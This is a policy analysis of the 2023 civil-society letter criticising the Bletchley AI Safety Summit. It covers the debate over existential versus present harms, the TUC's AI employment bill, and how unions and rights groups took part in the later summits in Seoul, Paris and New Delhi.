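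The summaries are short, and the organisers kept the press out of the roundtables, so someone may have brought up AI's effect on work without a chair recording it. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told reporters afterwards that AI would change the workplace and that she wanted more unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits, according to Computer Weekly. Still, the omission from the summaries fits Camrose's answer that the summit was not about the labour market.

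At a separate event the day before the summit, Mary Towers, a policy officer at the TUC, described how employers were already using AI to recruit, direct and assess staff. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, she said this had led to unfair decisions that ignored context, breaches of privacy, an unsustainable pace of work, and decisions that people struggled to challenge. Her preferred remedy was collective agreements between unions and employers, which can adapt to new technology faster than legislation.

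The charge of neglect is therefore strong for work and for the police use of AI that the signatories named, weak for elections, and only partly right for bias. Clifford himself told MPs that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk". He counted bias as a safety risk, but said that governments still disagreed about whether discrimination and unequal economic effects were safety risks.

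### Were other forums dealing with it?

Governments had two days at Bletchley and had never met to discuss AI safety before, which is a good reason for choosing a narrow subject. Clifford said that in the summer the organisers would probably have been satisfied just to get safety onto the international agenda. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, credited the government with defining the scope precisely and judged the summit a substantive contribution to global governance. Ciaran Martin, the former cyber security chief, wrote in a commentary for the Blavatnik School of Government that nobody had held a Bletchley-style conversation before the internet's designers built it without security in mind. He hoped the summit would help to avoid repeating that mistake with AI.

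This defence works only if someone else was dealing with the harms the summit left out. Internationally, that was a reasonable claim, since the EU was negotiating its AI Act and President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI that covered much more than safety testing.

It was less convincing in Britain, as MPs found at the committee's hearing on 8 November. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked which regulator would stop deepfakes from disrupting an election. Mian, the DSIT official, named the Electoral Commission but could not say whether it had the powers it needed. He said ministers had no current plans for an AI bill because they had not seen evidence that regulators lacked powers. The Information Commissioner, for example, had already taken enforcement action.

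Clark also asked about the government's standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms. It was voluntary, and by his count it had produced six reports in more than a year. Mian agreed that the standard needed more work. Clark did not dispute the value of testing frontier models, but he said that there were "here-and-now risks" and that it was important to deal with both at once.

James Farrar, general secretary of the drivers' union ADCU, was harsher. In the union's statement on the Uber penalties, he said the government was "busy dismantling the few protections workers do have" against automated decisions, through a data protection bill then before Parliament. If he was right, the domestic process that officials pointed to was making one of the harms named in the letter harder to fight.

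### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Abeba Birhane, an adviser on AI accountability at the Mozilla Foundation, spoke at the same event as Towers. According to Computer Weekly, she argued that stories about extinction had no scientific basis and gave developers a smokescreen for avoiding responsibility. Her audits had found that larger training datasets contained more hateful material, contrary to the common assumption that the good would cancel out the bad. She also described a model that wrote a scientific paper on the health benefits of eating crushed glass. She said companies were racing to build the biggest model and left little time to check it before release.

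Birhane's examples are good evidence of carelessness, but they don't show why developers talk about extinction. Some of the people giving the warnings had no product to protect, including Yoshua Bengio, the academic the government chose to chair its scientific report. Teo's roundtable also raised the possibility of a pause in some frontier development, which would be an expensive way to distract from current harms for a company that wanted to sell its next model. UKTN's guest article *The AI Safety Summit was a success and right to focus on frontier risks* (2023) argued that people should take such warnings at face value.

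Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, told the summit that the computing power behind AI had grown ten-million-fold in a decade, and that "no one in this room knows, for sure" what the next increases would bring. He compared AI with medicines and nuclear power, which society checks for danger before it has proof of disaster. This is a good argument for studying the risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't show how much of a government's time it deserves.

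Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, rejected the choice between the two kinds of risk. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, delivered at the American embassy in London on 1 November, Harris (2023) said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons demanded global action. She also described a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were "not existential" for them. She wanted AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, and announced that ten philanthropic organisations had committed an initial $200 million to causes that included workers' rights.

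Schaake's group used "existential" in much the same way when it described a threat to democracy. The wider meaning makes a moral point well, but it can also hide the practical difference between a wrongful imprisonment, which a court can end and compensate, and an extinction, which nobody can put right. Harris's argument for a broad definition of safety doesn't depend on calling both "existential".

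The four British national academies, for science, medicine, engineering and the humanities and social sciences, also wanted governments to address both. In a joint statement after the summit, published by the Royal Academy of Engineering, they welcomed its progress but said that near-term risks could erode public trust and slow the adoption of useful technology. They also wanted the public to take a meaningful part from the outset. The letter's signatories had reached a similar position, but they were more concerned about the people AI harmed than about its adoption.

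*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on distraction, conducted with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 each from Britain and the United States, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

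Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The existential headlines did make people think AI more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Compared with the control group, those ratings changed as follows:

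| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Up 0.18 (first) | Up 0.12 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Up 0.36 (second) | Up 0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Down 0.42 (second) | Up 0.11 |

Only the first figure, a rise of 0.18, was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their results. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction theory, came very close to significance but did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

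This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about bias or job losses. It can't show what years of such coverage would do, and the participants came from a commercial survey panel. Hoes put the finding carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

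More importantly for the letter, the experiments did not test policymakers. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but a minister has a limited budget and limited time in Parliament, and a summit has room for only so many sessions. In that sense the signatories were right that putting some topics on an agenda means leaving out others, and a session on work was among the things left out at Bletchley.

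The Sunak government's general reluctance to regulate explains the lack of new laws on present harms better than distraction by existential risk does. The government did not propose a law on frontier models either, and relied on companies' voluntary agreement to testing. It did pay for testing frontier models, but nobody has shown that the money would otherwise have gone to employment rights or audits of police software.

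Campaigners worried about extinction may also have reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that messages about existential risk had failed to produce lasting public mobilisation, while concern rose when people heard about nearer harms such as disruption to jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, the TUC's focus was better suited to winning public support than the government's.

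### Is "remote" still the right word?

In 2023 Teo's group gave three reasons why people could still control AI fairly easily. Systems needed a human to prompt them, generally failed at planning towards a goal over time, and could do little in the real world. The group expected all three limits to weaken, and they have. The leading models of late 2026 can work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks and act online with little prompting. These advances make it much harder to defend the signatories' description of the risk as "remote", though they don't prove that humans will lose control of AI.

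Their examples are also still current. On 17 August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without properly informing them, as Reuters reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). It would be the second-largest penalty under the GDPR. Uber said it strongly disagreed with the decision and would appeal.

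## Did the letter change who takes part in AI policy?

The signatories asked to take part in the Bletchley summit and the work that followed. Over the next three years, unions and rights groups got more chances to speak at international summits, but there is little evidence that the letter was the reason. Some of the best-known efforts to widen the debate had begun before the coordinators sent it.

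### The events around the summit

On 7 October, more than three weeks before the letter, Rachel Coldicutt announced the AI and Society Forum in *AI Safety is a Social Problem* (2023). Coldicutt's research group, Careful Industries, held the forum in London on 31 October, and Mary Towers and Abeba Birhane spoke there. About 150 people from civil society came, hoping to write an alternative agenda for the summit. In *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires*, Coldicutt counted 18 sessions, on subjects including AI at borders, automation in schools and labour organising. The only minister Coldicutt mentions is Ed Husic of Australia, who came for a side conversation.

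The AI Fringe was larger and ran all week, in London and elsewhere in the UK. Its organisers wanted industry, academics and civil society in the same discussions, and opened them to the public. Unions took part. *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023), from the Institute for the Future of Work, reports that a Communication Workers Union representative told one Fringe conference how AI pushed postal workers to make more deliveries per shift for no extra pay. Sunak had left work off the formal agenda, but in his closing speech he called AI a "co-pilot" that would help people do their jobs. The institute speculated that the Fringe, the civil society guests or the Americans might have prompted this remark, which it considered shallow.

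Connected by Data, one of the letter's coordinators, also organised a People's Panel on AI. Hopkins Van Mil's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) announced it on 11 October. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people by lottery, would choose 12 members of the public at random. The 11 who took part came from across England. They went to Fringe events, questioned experts, followed the news from Bletchley and presented seven recommendations on 3 November, which Tim Davies (2023) set out in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*:

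- a global governing body of citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the global south included;
- a British system in which government and citizens make decisions together, using evidence from experts, industry and civil society;
- efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes and workplaces;
- training for people whose work changes, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into;
- a continuing national conversation, with the panel kept in being;
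- inclusive collaboration on a vision of AI that serves human needs;
- openness from everyone involved, for example through a "black box" recorder for AI models that companies would share when something went wrong.

The second recommendation is more specific than the letter's "equal seat", because it would give citizens a part in making decisions. The panel's members wanted to hear more about current harms and climate change, and also about practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction, so they didn't take sides over which risks mattered. Eleven people are too few to represent a country, but they had less of a stake in that argument than most of the people at Bletchley.

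Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, told the panel that the debate had not heard enough "from the people". Davies also mentioned responses from Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google, but none from the government. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, Davies reported that most members had agreed to stay involved and that two would speak at a techUK conference in December. Other members joined discussions about AI in education early the next year, according to Connected by Data (2024).

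The AI Fringe published a follow-up paper in February 2024, when the government responded to the consultation on its AI white paper. Its editors were encouraged that ministers had addressed bias, privacy and skills, but the civil society contributors wrote that public and civil society voices were still absent from decisions on AI policy. They also said that much of the work shown at the Fringe relied on goodwill and lacked proper funding. Even the industry contributors wanted ministers to prioritise the effects AI was already having.

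The demand for a permanent public role was still unmet in 2026, when a report with recommendations for the Scottish Government argued for a standing citizens' assembly. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* compared its findings with a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey, in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

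### The TUC's bill

The TUC had also set up a taskforce in September 2023, before the letter, to draft a law on AI at work. The barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters wrote the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, which the TUC published in April 2024. A committee that included Connected by Data, several unions, MPs from different parties and the technology trade association techUK advised on the bill, but the TUC kept the final say over the policy.

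The bill would cover any decision "taken or supported by" an AI system if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a worker or jobseeker. An employer couldn't avoid the bill by having a manager approve what the software proposed, which was roughly Uber's defence in Amsterdam.

A company that wanted to use software to help choose whom to dismiss would first have to assess the risks to health and safety, equality, data protection and human rights, and consult its staff. If it had to consult a union, it would have to start at least a month ahead and consult again every year. A worker chosen for dismissal could demand a personal explanation and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. If the employer had relied on the system unfairly, the dismissal would automatically be unfair in law.

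Allen and Masters also made some concessions to business. An employer facing a discrimination claim would have to prove that the system was not discriminatory, but it would have a defence if it had neither built nor altered the system and had audited it thoroughly beforehand. The bill also included a power to exempt the smallest firms.

Rishi Sunak's government had just confirmed that it had no plans for AI legislation. In a TUC statement (2024), the TUC's general secretary, Paul Nowak, accused it of "ducking this issue". Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?* noted that the bill had no government backing. But Labour was interested enough that its shadow employment minister, Justin Madders, agreed to contribute to the launch, according to the Morning Star.

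Labour won power that July. Its Plan to Make Work Pay had promised to deal with workplace surveillance and discriminatory decisions by algorithms, but the government didn't open its consultation on monitoring and AI-enabled decisions at work until two years later. The consultation ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026 (Employment Law Worldview's *UK government issues consultation on workplace monitoring technologies*, 2026). The law firm Littler called it the first significant step towards keeping those promises. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, expects the outcome to include a duty to consult unions or other worker representatives meaningfully (*Workplace surveillance technologies*).

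Such a duty would give workers a say in how their employer uses AI, which may matter more to them than a place at a summit. But the consultation may not lead to a law, and the unions' ties to the Labour Party are a more likely explanation for it than the letter. Several of the unions that signed are affiliated to the party and had better ways to reach its ministers.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved the opposite way. It allows organisations to make fully automated decisions about people in more circumstances than before, though with safeguards such as a right to human intervention. Labour promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but two years later Littler still described the government's approach to regulating AI as largely hands-off.

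### The institute and the companies

The civil society contributors to the Fringe paper thought the AI Safety Institute's remit was too narrow, even though it included bias and misinformation. They wanted the institute to study ordinary AI systems as well as frontier models, and to study them in places like hospitals and government offices, where many of the harms first appear.

In February 2025 Labour narrowed the body's focus further, renaming it the AI Security Institute and announcing that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, whom Sunak's government had not invited to Bletchley, was by then the technology secretary. The change removed one of the few official commitments from 2023 that matched the letter's examples, which included unfair profiling, a form of bias. It had less effect on who took part, because the institute had never offered unions or rights groups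 a share in its decisions.

In the same month, the government signed a non-binding memorandum with Anthropic that included an agreement to use the company's data on how people use AI to help Britain adapt its workforce. According to Computer Weekly's *TUC calls for government crackdown on business AI shortcuts*, the TUC responded to this and similar agreements, including one with OpenAI, by publishing a paper on collective bargaining. So an AI company had a formal agreement with ministers on the future of work, the subject unions know most about, while the TUC was responding from outside.

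Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025 and took a similar post at Microsoft. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised former ministers on new jobs, gave details of the Anthropic role in a letter, *Business Appointment Application* (2025). For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the UK government for Anthropic, contact it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government contracts. He also had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics. Those restrictions ended in July 2026, but he is also banned from using privileged information, and that ban has no end date.

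The committee found that Sunak's job at Anthropic could not reasonably be seen as a reward for anything he did as prime minister. He had never met Anthropic alone while in office, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. But the committee accepted that people might see the appointment as giving Anthropic unfair access and influence. Sunak said he would donate his pay to a charity he and his wife founded. None of this is evidence of his motives in 2023.

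### Seoul and Paris

South Korea and the UK held the next summit in May 2024, partly online. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the participants, so readers can compare them with the Bletchley list.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments other than the UK | 27 | 19 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 |

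The letter had no visible effect on the guest list for the event six months later. That event was smaller and every group lost places, but academia and civil society lost by far the most, falling from 38% of the list to 18%, while industry's share rose slightly. Four of the nine academic and civil society organisations were universities or research institutes. Only the Ada Lovelace Institute and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems for harm, resembled the groups that had signed the letter. The list again included no union.

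The Paris summit in February 2025 was different, and its organisers called it "unprecedented in its inclusiveness", saying that more than 700 people and organisations had joined its working groups (*Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*). Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, shared a panel on work with the heads of Airbus, the recruitment company Adecco and the International Labour Organization. Her union described her as "one of the few" participants speaking directly for workers (*UNI GS to AI Action Summit*, 2025). The deputy head of the International Trade Union Confederation also spoke (The Guardian Nigeria, *Trade union rights are key to technological transformation, ITUC insists*). Both federations had signed the 2023 letter.

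UNI also brought African Tech Workers Rising, a project for the content moderators and other data workers whose absence Chinasa Okolo had criticised at Bletchley. More than 70 employers signed a pledge that included collective bargaining and consultation with unions. Hoffman welcomed the pledge in UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025), but said it was no replacement for regulation.

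Other unions were still outside the summit. French unions held a "counter-summit" in a theatre less than a kilometre away, where a worker from the national employment service blamed AI for staff cuts and worse help for the unemployed, according to VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation, which also signed the 2023 letter, wrote to President Macron asking for better union representation at future summits, as Pascale Davies (2025) reported in *Major trade union group calls on Macron and AI Summit*. The request suggests that it did not consider two speakers an equal seat.

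Rights groups had similar complaints. Amnesty International (2025) called civil society's part in the main agenda "wholly inadequate" and criticised the organisers for not helping campaigners who needed visas, particularly those from poorer countries. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, attended but regretted that the summit put business first (EDRi). But groups behind a letter from 100 organisations about AI's environmental damage were due to speak at a summit forum, according to TACD's *Days before the AI Action Summit, 100 civil society organisations urge policymakers*.

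The final statement covered much that the 2023 signatories had wanted to discuss, including jobs, human rights and market concentration. Sixty-one countries signed it, but the UK and the United States refused. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* quoted Jeni Tennison, executive director of Connected by Data, who wondered whether the UK objected to anything in the text or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

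### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the first in the series that the public could attend. The organisers recorded 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley.

Apar Gupta (2026), in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, analysed the programme of 793 public events before the summit opened. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and companies and industry associations another 35%. That left roughly a quarter, or about 200 events, for everyone else. But chief executives had their own roundtable, while labour leaders and human rights defenders had no platform of similar rank.

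Organisers did not let civil society attend the most important day, when Prime Minister Modi spoke to heads of state and executives, according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. The researchers did have some access, and ran a side event for more than 400 people. They described a "participation paradox", in which civil society gets more invitations to speak but almost no part in setting the agenda or making decisions.

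Amnesty International said in *Global/India* (2026) that strong engagement with civil society on rights had been "woefully absent from the start". The content of the India summit's sessions supports this criticism, though it would be too harsh as a claim about attendance. The Institute for Human Rights and Business found in *India AI Summit* (2026) that job losses, exclusion from welfare by algorithm and poor conditions for data workers were marginal or missing.

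### Did a broader agenda help?

The three later summits dropped "safety" from their titles, and their agendas grew to include jobs, development and the environment. This nominally addressed the letter's complaint about a narrow focus on frontier risks, but it also gave governments and companies more room to promote investment. Nimalan Nadesalingam, in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, compares the recent summits to trade fairs and says that hundreds of industry delegates heavily outnumbered about 150 academics in New Delhi.

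Unions gained most in Paris, where work was an official theme, so the agenda affects who gets invited, but it has had much less effect on who decides. A broad agenda may even weaken civil society's influence, because a government can give critics a session on their own subject and negotiate with companies elsewhere. Hickok and colleagues want future hosts to put governments, companies and civil society in the same discussions, and to track what happens to the promises made.

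France designed the Paris summit to attract investment, and India designed the New Delhi summit to help it lead the global south. The letter therefore deserves neither credit for the Paris summit nor blame for the New Delhi one.

### How people remember it

Most of those who looked back on Bletchley in 2026 remembered the debate over existing harms better than the letter itself. The AI Now Institute, which had signed the letter, recalled in an essay that the summit's emphasis on existential risk had made that debate heated. It said only a tiny minority of civil society had ever reached the closed second-day meetings between governments and industry, and asked whether campaigners should attend summits at all when they might achieve more at home. Okolo, who had signed the attendees' communique at Bletchley, was less ready to give up on summits. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*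 (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), she and Sacha Alanoca called for civil society to help design the next agenda and for financial and visa support for those who needed it.

Tennison recalled the letter in a 2026 article for the Deccan Herald. She stood by its criticism, writing that Bletchley had felt out of touch with public concerns and was "undoubtedly an exclusive affair". But she now thought it was the closest any of the summits had come to concrete government commitments with real requirements for technology companies, and to bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics. She also wrote that the few civil society guests had visibly influenced the official summary of the discussions. This is a considerable concession from the head of an organisation that coordinated the letter. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, and Tennison hopes its tradition of direct democracy will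 give the public a bigger part, provided the planning doesn't start too late.
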